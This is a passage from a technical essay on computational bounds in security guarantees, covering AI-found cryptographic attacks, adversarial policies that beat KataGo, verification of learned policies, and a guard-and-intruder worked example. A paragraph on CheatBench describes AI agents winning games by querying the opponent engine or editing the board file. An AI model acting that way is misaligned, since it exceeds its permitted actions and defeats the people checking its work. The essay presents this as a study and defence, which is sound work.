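Two other results from autumn 2026 changed the growth rates but not practical running times. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables. Many hardness proofs had assumed this hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the parameters of the model's algorithm that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer. The algorithm therefore doesn't help the verifier in the satisfiability game at any size that anyone could play.

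In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices. ML-KEM, a current standard for exchanging encryption keys, relies on lattices of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by 21 cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(log n) when the number of components is fixed and n measures the size of each. This is far below exponential, but the hidden constants are so large that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would not be nearly enough to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM. If every hidden constant were 1, the attack would take only 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256, the value ML-KEM uses.

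| Result | How the cost grows | Cost at a particular size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | Still exponential | HAWK-256: down from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps |
| Satisfiability algorithm | Now below exponential | Still exhaustive search with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Now far below exponential as n grows | Smallest ML-KEM: over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than older attacks |

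Asymptotic limits thus only partly answer Dima and Jamroga's objection to fixed bounds. They remove the need to choose between 10 symbols and 11, but a deployed system has one key size, and its designer still has to decide whether 2³⁸ steps are too few. The same applies to arguments for particular standards. A supporter of ML-KEM, quoted critically in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), cites a proof that random instances of ML-KEM's underlying problem are as hard as the worst instances of a lattice problem. This proof is asymptotic and assumes that the worst instances are hard.

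An estimate of a problem's hardness is more trustworthy when people have put more effort into breaking the problem. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and that too few people have analysed the problems behind public-key cryptography. Two Dutch cryptographers had already come close to the attack, and Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. Ducas considers the last step easier than finding the right approach. But if the approach is already in the literature, an attacker needs only the last step, which now costs about as much as a year of an engineer's time.

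Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM, do not have these weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods, so outside analysts cannot work out how much the affected estimates should change.

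Intensive searches for attacks can also strengthen an estimate. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and CIRG counts Anthropic's other results as evidence for schemes that use unstructured lattices. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic has become less confident that schemes using structured lattices will hold up over time.

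An analyst who relies on a limit on computing time should state the scheme, the key size and the best attack known at the time of the proof, because the guarantee has to change when someone finds a better attack. CIRG recommends building systems that let engineers quickly replace a broken scheme, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations so that one discovery is less likely to defeat them all.

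## Judging learned policies as attackers and defenders

The difficulty of an attack on encryption depends on how much computation it takes. The same is now true of many attacks on multi-agent systems, because a program can learn a strategy by playing. This strategy is called a learned policy, and it is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program plays the game many times, and the parameters are adjusted to favour the actions that earned better results.

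### Where a network falls on each scale

A network whose only input is the current state is a memoryless strategy. A recurrent network also passes a list of numbers from one step to the next. On a real computer that list has a fixed number of bits, so the network is in principle a finite-memory strategy, but 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰⁰ memory states.

Even a tiny network can correspond to a long rule list. Suppose a guard has 20 sensors and should act when at least ten of them are on. A single artificial neuron can do this with 21 parameters, by adding up the inputs and comparing the sum with a threshold. A memoryless rule list for the same behaviour must mention sensors at least 110 times, by a classical lower bound for Boolean formulas. That is more than twice the 50-symbol limit suggested for vote selling, although the strategy fits into one sentence and takes almost no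 compute to train or run.

Training can also miss strategies with very short lists. Suppose a safe opens after an agent enters the right twelve digits, and the model has a label for each position in the code. A list of twelve symbols is enough to open the safe, but a learner that gets no feedback until the last digit has to find the one correct combination out of a trillion by chance.

We can therefore infer very little from a bound on rule length about what training can find. A proof that no attacker of size 50 succeeds does not cover the single neuron, and the twelve-symbol code may still succeed even if a training run fails.

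### Attacks on KataGo

Researchers have studied learned attackers most closely in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

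Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. Freezing the opponent makes the attacker's task much easier because only one player still has a choice, as in the product graph described earlier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained attackers against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that this is why a compact network is enough.

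The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training for about 20 days on one data-centre graphics processor. That is 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

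When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

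KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then lost nearly every game. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The first was the developers' own remedy after longer training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, chosen because KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

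| Defender | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

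The ring attack also beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, and beat the transformer in 78%. More search does help the defender. The outside attacker in the last row won only 4% of games once its opponent used 4,096 visits.

The nine-round defender had learned to beat every earlier attacker in the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, but that the defences do not work against new variants, even ones that people can hardly tell apart from the old. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited how many variants the defender could practise against.

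A later defence faced an easier test and appeared more successful. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that started from positions with a ring, Wang and colleagues' attacker beat the combined network 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional one. Nobody trained a new attacker against the combined network, so the figures only measure its resistance to an existing attack.

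### Attacks that people can learn

One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from records of the program's games. Playing without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest professionals, won an official game against KataGo in July 2026 by playing ordinary Go, but he needed a head start of two stones (Cheon, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*).

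The trained attacker loses to amateur Go players, so an analyst cannot assume that a very strong defender is safe from weak opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a fighting game, where people could beat trained agents "rather consistently" by staying on the defensive and adding well-timed low kicks.

The ring attack also shows how much a size limit depends on the propositions used as labels. A player can explain the attack in a few words, but a ring can have many shapes and lie almost anywhere on the board. If each proposition describes a single point, the rule list is enormous, and a check with a small k would class the attack as too complicated for people. A proposition for "these stones form a ring" would make the list far shorter.

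### What a failed search for attacks shows

By the time Wang and colleagues published their attack, many professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo for years, apparently without exploiting the ring weakness. KataGo had also trained against itself for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, and either side would have gained from finding the weakness. Self-play can leave errors even in much smaller games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero's training method, on which KataGo's is based, in Connect Four and Chomp, where perfect play is known. The programs became strong but did not routinely play perfectly.

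Training attackers explores only some of the possible strategies, so it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes its own measurements as lower bounds and reports the best of three separately trained attackers to tighten the bound.

How robust an agent appears can depend on which attackers it is tested against. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied attackers that slightly distort what an agent observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another, so an agent may look robust only because nobody tuned the attackers to it. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

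Matches between ordinary players cannot replace tests against opponents trained to exploit them. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against such an opponent. The study trained only one of these opponents per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

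### Verifying a simpler copy of a network

Model checking can sometimes prove that a learned policy is a safe defender, which testing against trained attackers cannot do. If the network is memoryless and the model is small enough to list every state, the analyst can run the network in each state, keep only the actions it chooses for the defender, and check the remaining paths. Running the network on a million states takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond per state. The result holds against every opponent limited to the behavior allowed by the model.

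For larger systems, the analyst can extract a simpler copy of the network and verify the copy instead. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The analyst records what the network does in many states and fits a tree to the records. Each branch becomes a rule. A tree with three questions on every branch gives a list of rules at most 45 symbols long, while a tree with ten gives a list of up to about 24,500 symbols.

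The length of such a list hardly matters for the check, because there is only one candidate to test. For example, Aruta and colleagues check a list that a language model proposes.

The copy of a recurrent network has to be an automaton. One method of building it runs the network on many histories and assigns two histories to the same memory state if the network acts the same way after both for every continuation tried. The network may still act differently after the two histories on an untried continuation, so the automaton can be wrong.

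The simplest way to use a verified copy is to deploy it in place of the network. The guarantee then applies exactly, although the copy may play worse. If the network is deployed instead, the analyst has to account for cases where the two choose different actions.

Suppose the network and its copy start in the same state and face the same opponent with the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they follow the same path. If the probability that they disagree is at most ε at each step, the probability that they disagree at least once in T steps is at most the sum of these probabilities, Tε. In every run without a disagreement, the network violates the requirement only if the copy does. Hence

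P(network violates) ≤ P(copy violates) + Tε.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the network's risk is at most 10 percentage points higher than the copy's, so it is at most 10% if the checker has proved the copy safe. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. To limit the added risk to 1 percentage point over 100 steps, ε would have to be 0.0001. Testing can bound ε if the test states are independent and resemble those in real play. For example, 3,000 test states without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.001.

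### Opponents who change the situations

The weak point is the assumption that real play resembles the tests, because an opponent influences which states arise. Suppose play against ordinary opponents visits 1,000 states equally often, and the network and its copy disagree in one of them. Tests will estimate ε at about 0.001. An attacker who can steer the game into that state will make the network and its copy disagree in every run, and if the network's action there is a serious mistake, the attack will succeed every time. The derivation is still correct, but the estimate of ε applies only to the opponents used in the tests.

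*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes this risk for networks trained to copy an expert. Such a network may reproduce the expert's games perfectly and still lose to an opponent who forces it into unfamiliar positions. Testing it against a perfect player is not enough, because a perfect player in a losing position prolongs the game instead of setting a trap. The study therefore used an opponent built to exploit the network's errors.

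Attackers can also look for errors directly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess-playing networks with an attacker that always makes the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply, and compares it with one that picks legal moves at random. An estimate of ε from random play would describe only the random attacker.

Two remedies avoid ε. The first is to run the network in every state that the copy can reach against any opponent. If the network and the copy agree in all of these states, the copy's proof also holds for the network. This check may be feasible even when the whole model is too large to check, because the copy's choices may keep play within a small part of it.

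The other remedy is a filter, often called a shield. For a safety goal under perfect information, the algorithm for plain ATL finds all the states from which the defender can stay safe. The filter overrides the network's action only when that action could lead out of this set, and replaces it with one that cannot. The guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, provided that the filter works correctly and receives the true state.

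### Verifying the network directly

If the states contain real numbers, such as aircraft positions, nobody can list them all, so direct verification analyzes the network's calculation instead.

Many networks consist of sums and units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has two cases, and within each combination of cases the network is a linear formula. Exact methods use a solver to search these combinations for an input that leads to a forbidden action. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, even for one network used once.

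The encoding needs a copy of each agent's network for every step. Two agents with 100 units each need 2,000 units over ten steps, which gives up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, though a good solver can discard most of them in groups. A game in which KataGo makes 100 moves with 4,096 visits each can involve about 400,000 runs of its network. If the number of steps is unlimited and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide every case, because a recurrent network of this kind can simulate any Turing machine.

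Faster methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every output for a given range of inputs. Andam and colleagues use such ranges to estimate how much a distorted observation can change an agent's action. The ranges can be much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Errors also accumulate from step to step, and a range that doubles in width at each step is 1,024 times as wide after ten steps. A range that contains no bad state proves safety, but one that contains a bad state does not prove danger, because the agent may never be able to reach that state.

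| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network in every reachable state | The network, against every opponent | Someone has to be able to list the states |
| Search the cases with a solver | The network, for a fixed number of steps | Cases multiply with units, agents and steps |
| Calculate ranges | The network, for a fixed number of steps | Wide ranges often settle nothing |
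| Verify a copy and deploy the copy | The copy, against every opponent | The copy may play worse |
| Verify a copy and deploy the network | The network, with up to Tε of added risk | Valid only for opponents like those in the test |

These direct methods also assume that the network is fixed. Verifying what agents can achieve when their strategies have not been chosen requires searching for a strategy as well, as NatATL does with rule lists.

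### Language models in repeated games

Companies are starting to use language models as buyers, sellers and negotiators that repeatedly meet the same opponents. If the models played like the small automata in the section on stability, analysts could predict their behavior and check their equilibria with a low memory limit.

There is some evidence that learned policies play simple strategies, but little that they do so reliably. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews experiments in which widely used models often relied on "brittle heuristics" or played inconsistently. Cooperation emerged in some of the experiments, including several from 2025, but it depended on the opponent and on seemingly minor changes to the instructions, which would not affect how a small automaton plays.

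More optimistically, Kang also proves that if agents learn from past rounds how their opponents play, and eventually respond almost optimally to what they have learned, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each agent initially considers its opponents' actual strategies possible. It also excludes games such as odds and evens, in which a player who commits to one action loses to an opponent who anticipates it. The previous results about memory mattered most in those games. Even where the theorem applies, the equilibrium can be bad for the designer, as in the learned collusion described earlier.

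Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, which played against copies of itself in five repeated games under three decision procedures. According to the theory, a model that predicts only the opponent's next move and responds to it can settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, but it generally cannot sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. A model can sustain such cooperation if it forms a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and compares long-term plans. The simulation results matched these predictions.

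The same network can therefore behave like a simpler or a more sophisticated player, depending on the procedure around it. Kang's experiments test whether play reaches equilibrium, not how many memory states are needed to reproduce that play. Even if a two-state automaton matched a model's moves in every recorded game, that would not show that the model is limited to two-state strategies. A model that sees the transcript of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma could in principle react differently to each of 4¹⁰⁰ histories. It can also count the rounds, so an equilibrium that relies on players being unable to count to the last one gives no assurance about such a model.

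### Actions missing from the model

All of these guarantees assume that the agents choose only among the actions in the model. In a model of Go, a player can place a stone or pass, but a program that plays Go through a computer may be able to do much more.

*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, includes games of chess and Go that agents have to win from favourable positions against strong programs such as KataGo. The agents have tools for making moves, opening files and sending requests to other programs. An agent can find an address in the opponent's settings and use it to request the best move. It can also change the position on the board by making a valid edit to the game file. A proof about the rules of Go covers neither action, however large its bound k.

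An analyst can reduce this gap by deriving the list of actions from an agent's permissions instead of its task. If the agent can write to the file that stores the board, the model should include an action that changes the board to any position. Most safety claims will then fail until someone removes the permission. An engineer can also put a gate that allows only the model's actions between the agent and the system. The proof then covers whatever the agent attempts, as long as the gate blocks every other action and the agent has no other way to reach the system.

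## A worked example: one guard and two doors

This example applies these methods together to a small invented system. A robot guards a building with two doors. In each round, the robot stands at the left or right door while an intruder either waits or tries a door. Trying the unguarded door leads to a breach, and trying the guarded one sets off an alarm. Either event ends the game.

The intruder knows the guard's program and sees where the guard has stood so far. It does not know the program's starting phase, because a hidden first move sets it. Research on patrols often makes similar assumptions. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025), the attacker knows the defender's strategy, watches the defender's movements and can wait as long as necessary for the best moment.

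The owner of the building wants to claim ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≤k F breach, which means that no intruder strategy of size at most k is sure to get in. This is an inability claim, and its bound restricts the attacker. In the model, the labels *left* and *right* record where the guard stood in the latest round. The opening state has no label, and the intruder's actions have no effect there, so the intruder sees one guard position before it can act. Its actions also have no effect after the game has ended.

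### Left, left, right, right

The first guard repeats the roster left, left, right, right. The intruder may start watching at any of these four steps, so there are four possible phases. A memoryless intruder reacts only to the guard's latest position. It can choose from three actions after a left and three after a right, so there are nine possible rules.

| After a left | After a right | Phases that lead to a breach | A phase in which the rule fails |
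|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0 of 4 | any |
| wait | try left | 3 of 4 | second right |
| wait | try right | 1 of 4 | first right |
| try left | wait | 1 of 4 | first left |
| try right | wait | 3 of 4 | second left |
| try left | try left | 2 of 4 | first left |
| try left | try right | 2 of 4 | first left |
| try right | try left | 2 of 4 | second left |
| try right | try right | 2 of 4 | second left |

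None of the nine rules is sure to succeed. After a single left, the guard may stay or move, so an intruder that tries either door then fails in one of the two phases, and the same is true after a single right. An intruder that never takes this risk waits forever. The owner's claim is therefore true of memoryless strategies at every k, although two of the nine rules get in from three of the four phases, which is a 75% success rate if all phases are equally likely.

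An intruder with recall needs only two rules:

1. if the last two positions were left and left, try left;
2. otherwise, wait.

After two lefts the guard always moves to the right door, and every phase leads to two lefts by the fifth position, so the intruder always gets in. The first condition is ⊤* · left · left, which counts as three symbols because the measure of Jamroga and colleagues skips the opening ⊤*. The default rule adds one symbol, so the list has size 4. No list of size 3 works, because it has at most two symbols for a condition other than the default, and two symbols are too few to connect two rounds.

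Berthon and colleagues count every symbol, including the opening ⊤*, so the same list has size 8 in their logic. A bound of 5 therefore excludes this attack under their measure but includes it under the other.

A slightly longer list is faster. The guard is never at the door where it stood two rounds earlier, so the intruder can try that door. This list takes seven symbols and works as soon as the intruder has seen two of the guard's positions.

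The owner could have found the problem without choosing k by using an upper approximation, which lets the intruder see the phase. The intruder then has a winning action in every phase. This alone does not prove that the real intruder can win, but it shows that the memoryless check was not enough.

A longer roster doesn't help the guard. Suppose a deterministic program has n possible starting phases. If every phase that fits what the intruder has seen puts the guard at the same door next, the intruder can safely try the other door. Otherwise, watching one more round rules out at least one phase. This can happen at most n − 1 times, so an intruder with enough memory is sure to get in after seeing at most n positions.

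The argument depends on the intruder getting through a door instantly. In an example by Kůr and colleagues, attacks take time. A defender patrols three targets, and an attack takes four time units on the first and eight on each of the others. The defender's route takes six units, so an attacker can succeed at the first target by waiting until the defender leaves it. A different fixed route returns to the first target every four units and to each of the others every eight, so it stops every attack without randomness.

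### A roster that looks random

The second guard takes its roster from a 16-bit shift register, a row of sixteen cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. In each round the register adds four of these bits. It stores a 1 as the newest bit if the sum is odd and a 0 if it is even, and discards the oldest bit. The guard stands at the left door for 0 and at the right door for 1. If the four bits are from 4, 13, 15 and 16 rounds ago, the roster repeats only after 65,535 rounds.

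Such registers generate seemingly random bits with little hardware. *An Open-Source LFSR-Based Stochastic Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron in SkyWater 130 nm* (2026) describes a chip that uses a 16-bit register for this purpose. Sixteen cells allow 65,536 combinations, and the register goes through all of them except the one with all zeros. A register holding all zeros would produce zeros forever, so the chip includes logic that resets the register if it reaches that state.

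The intruder can predict the guard after seeing sixteen positions, because they reveal the whole content of the register. The guard's next position is on the right if an odd number of the four relevant positions were on the right. A rule list cannot add up bits from different rounds, so it has to list the eight combinations in which that number is odd. Each combination needs a pattern of sixteen positions, with ⊤ wherever either position will do. Each pattern has sixteen labels and fifteen dots, which make 31 symbols. Eight patterns, seven union signs and a default rule make 8 × 31 + 7 + 1 = 256 symbols. Giving each pattern its own rule removes the union signs and reduces the size to 249.

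Most of this length only saves the intruder time. The intruder can instead wait for only one of the eight patterns, for example "right 16 rounds ago, and left 15, 13 and 4 rounds ago". When this pattern appears, the guard's next position is right, so the intruder tries left. The list for this pattern has 31 + 1 = 32 symbols. The pattern fits 4,096 of the 65,535 register contents, or about one in sixteen, so the intruder seldom has to wait long.

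An even shorter list uses the fact that the register never produces sixteen zeros in a row, so the guard must move right after fifteen lefts. "After fifteen lefts, try left; otherwise wait" takes 15 + 14 + 1 = 30 symbols. But fifteen lefts in a row occur only once per cycle, so the intruder has to see 32,782 positions on average before it acts, and up to 65,549 if it starts watching just after the run has begun.

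| Intruder's plan against the register | Symbols | Positions seen, on average | Time at one round a minute | Sufficient memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for fifteen lefts | 30 | 32,782 | 23 days | 15 |
| Wait for one pattern | 32 | about 31 | half an hour | 65,535 |
| Use all eight patterns | 249 | 17 | 17 minutes | 65,535 |

The 23-day plan and the half-hour plan are almost equally simple when measured by symbols, but the 23-day plan looks thousands of times simpler when measured by memory states. Neither measure is a good guide to how much work a plan takes to program. If a Python list `b` holds the positions seen so far as zeros and ones, the expression `b[-4]^b[-13]^b[-15]^b[-16]` predicts the next position. The expression has 26 characters, and the program only needs to store two bytes of past positions. Even an intruder who didn't know which bits the register adds could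 work them out from 32 positions with a standard algorithm.

A list shorter than 30 symbols may exist, but no intruder can be sure of the next position before seeing fifteen of them. Every shorter sequence of positions is followed by left at one point in the roster and by right at another. VITAMIN's tests with recall cut histories off at height 5, so they would have found no attack at any k.

An exact check is still feasible. The analyst can track the set of phases that the intruder considers possible after each sequence of positions. There are about 131,000 such sets, so an ordinary computer can go through them quickly. This check covers intruders with any amount of memory, whereas trying all rule lists with up to 30 symbols is infeasible.

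An intruder trained by machine learning may not need to be told the program. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained neural networks on number generators that use multiplication instead of a shift register. In one experiment, the generator had a 16-bit state and revealed only one bit per step. For generators with constants not seen in training, the network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy. An intruder that predicted the guard this well would nearly always get in, but it would not refute the owner's claim, because a single failed attempt is enough to make that claim true.

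### A fair coin

The third guard tosses a fair coin in each round, and the intruder learns the result only after acting, so no intruder can get in with probability above 1/2.

To see this, consider round t. The intruder decides whether to try a door on the basis of earlier positions and perhaps some coin tosses of its own. The guard's new toss is independent of all this, so whichever door the intruder tries is unguarded with probability 1/2. The intruder can try only once, because any attempt ends the game. Adding up over all rounds gives

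P(breach) = Σₜ P(intruder tries a door in round t) × 1/2 = P(intruder ever tries a door) × 1/2 ≤ 1/2.

The proof holds however much memory or computing time the intruder has, and however long its rule is. No other program would let one guard do better, because an intruder that picks a door by tossing its own coin gets in half the time whatever program the guard uses. If a 50% risk is too high, the owner needs a second guard or a stronger door.

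This guarantee can be stated as an ability claim, namely that the guard has a strategy that avoids a breach with probability at least 1/2. In NatPATL, the probabilistic logic of Berthon and colleagues, that strategy has size 2, with one symbol for the rule "always toss the coin" and one for a default rule. The default rule never applies, but it is required because the last rule must name a definite action. NatPATL also limits the opponents to natural strategies, though of any size, so a positive verdict formally covers fewer intruders than the proof above.

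The proof depends on the alarm ending the game. If the alarm only drove the intruder away until the next night, the intruder could keep guessing, as in the earlier game with two channels, and would eventually get in with probability 1.

The coin must also be fair in every round, not just on average. Suppose a designer who dislikes long runs makes the guard switch doors after ten rounds in the same place. An observer who predicts every round would be right only about 50.05% of the time. But an intruder can wait until the guard has spent ten rounds in a row at one door, which takes about a thousand rounds on average, and then it knows where the guard will go next. The intruder's best chance of predicting the next position in any round therefore determines the risk. If that chance never exceeds some p, the same sum as before limits the risk to p.

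A guard without a physical source of randomness can use a cryptographic generator with a secret starting value, or seed. By the earlier argument about starting phases, an intruder with unlimited computing time is still sure to get in eventually. But if no fast program can tell the generator's bits from coin tosses, no fast intruder can get in noticeably more than half the time. Suppose a fast intruder could get in 60% of the time within a year. Anyone could then test an unknown source of bits by running the intruder against it many times. By the coin proof, the intruder would get in at most 50% of the time against real coin tosses, so a rate of 60% would reveal that the bits came from the generator.

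### Reading the coin first

Now suppose the guard tosses the coin a moment early and the intruder can read the result. This may happen if a server sends the guard's next position over an unencrypted radio link. The intruder then needs a strategy of only two symbols: "if the coin shows left, try right; otherwise try left". It always gets in on the first round it can act.

The coin is still fair, but the intruder now moves after the guard and knows the guard's choice, which makes the game turn-based. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) point out in *Concurrent Reachability Games* that randomised strategies are no more powerful than deterministic ones in turn-based games. A model in which both sides choose simultaneously would miss the attack, however large its k.

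An occasional leak is almost as bad. If the intruder can read one toss in a hundred and knows when it has done so, it can wait for such a toss and get in with probability 1. A noisy reading is less harmful. If the intruder's only information comes from a sensor that is right 60% of the time, the intruder gets in at most 60% of the time.

Adding guards can create a new secret to protect, because a random draw they share has to reach all of them without the intruder reading it. With two guards and three doors, a shared draw can leave exactly one door open, so the intruder gets in with probability 1/3. If each guard picks a door independently, both may pick the same one, and any given door is open with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

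Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study this difficulty in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, using an example in which two robots must push an object through the open side of a sliding door while an opponent decides which side is open. If the robots choose different sides, the object breaks. If both choose the closed side, they try again. When the robots share a coin toss that the opponent can't see, they eventually succeed with probability 1. When they toss separate fair coins, they succeed in each round with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2 and try again with probability 1/4, so overall they succeed a third of the time. Brice and colleagues report that no other way of tossing separately does better against an opponent who knows the robots' strategies.

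### The verdicts and a checklist

The five cases need different repairs, partly because their claims restrict different sides.

| Case | Claim and its form | Measure | Against a stronger intruder | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right, right | Inability: no memoryless intruder surely gets in | Symbols, without recall | False at size 4 with recall | Check with full recall and replace the roster |
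| Shift register | Inability: no intruder with a list of size k surely gets in | Symbols, with recall | False at size 30 or earlier | Use a cryptographic generator |
| Cryptographic generator | Inability: no fast intruder gets in noticeably more than half the time | Computing time | False if someone breaks the generator or learns the seed | Keep the generator replaceable and the seed secret |
| Hidden fair coin | Ability: the guard keeps the risk at 1/2 or less | No limit on the intruder | Still true | Add a guard if 1/2 is too high |
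| Coin read in advance | Ability: the same as for the hidden coin | No limit on the intruder | Already false at size 2, without recall | Toss later, hide the result or guard both doors |

Someone who has to give or judge such a guarantee can use this checklist:

1. Write down the claim and note whether its bound restricts the side you want to protect or the attacker.
2. State the measure, the counting rule, the labels, and whether strategies may use the past.
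3. Before choosing k, check an attacker who sees and remembers everything. If this attacker fails, no bound is necessary.
4. If the attacker succeeds, try to find out how much information, memory or computing time the attack really needs.
5. Work out how often the best attack succeeds, even if no attack is sure to.
6. Find out how long the attacker can wait and how often it can try, and judge the defence by its most predictable moment.
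7. List everything the attacker can read or change outside the model, including random choices made in advance.
8. Record the assumptions that would make the guarantee void if they failed, and decide who will watch for this.
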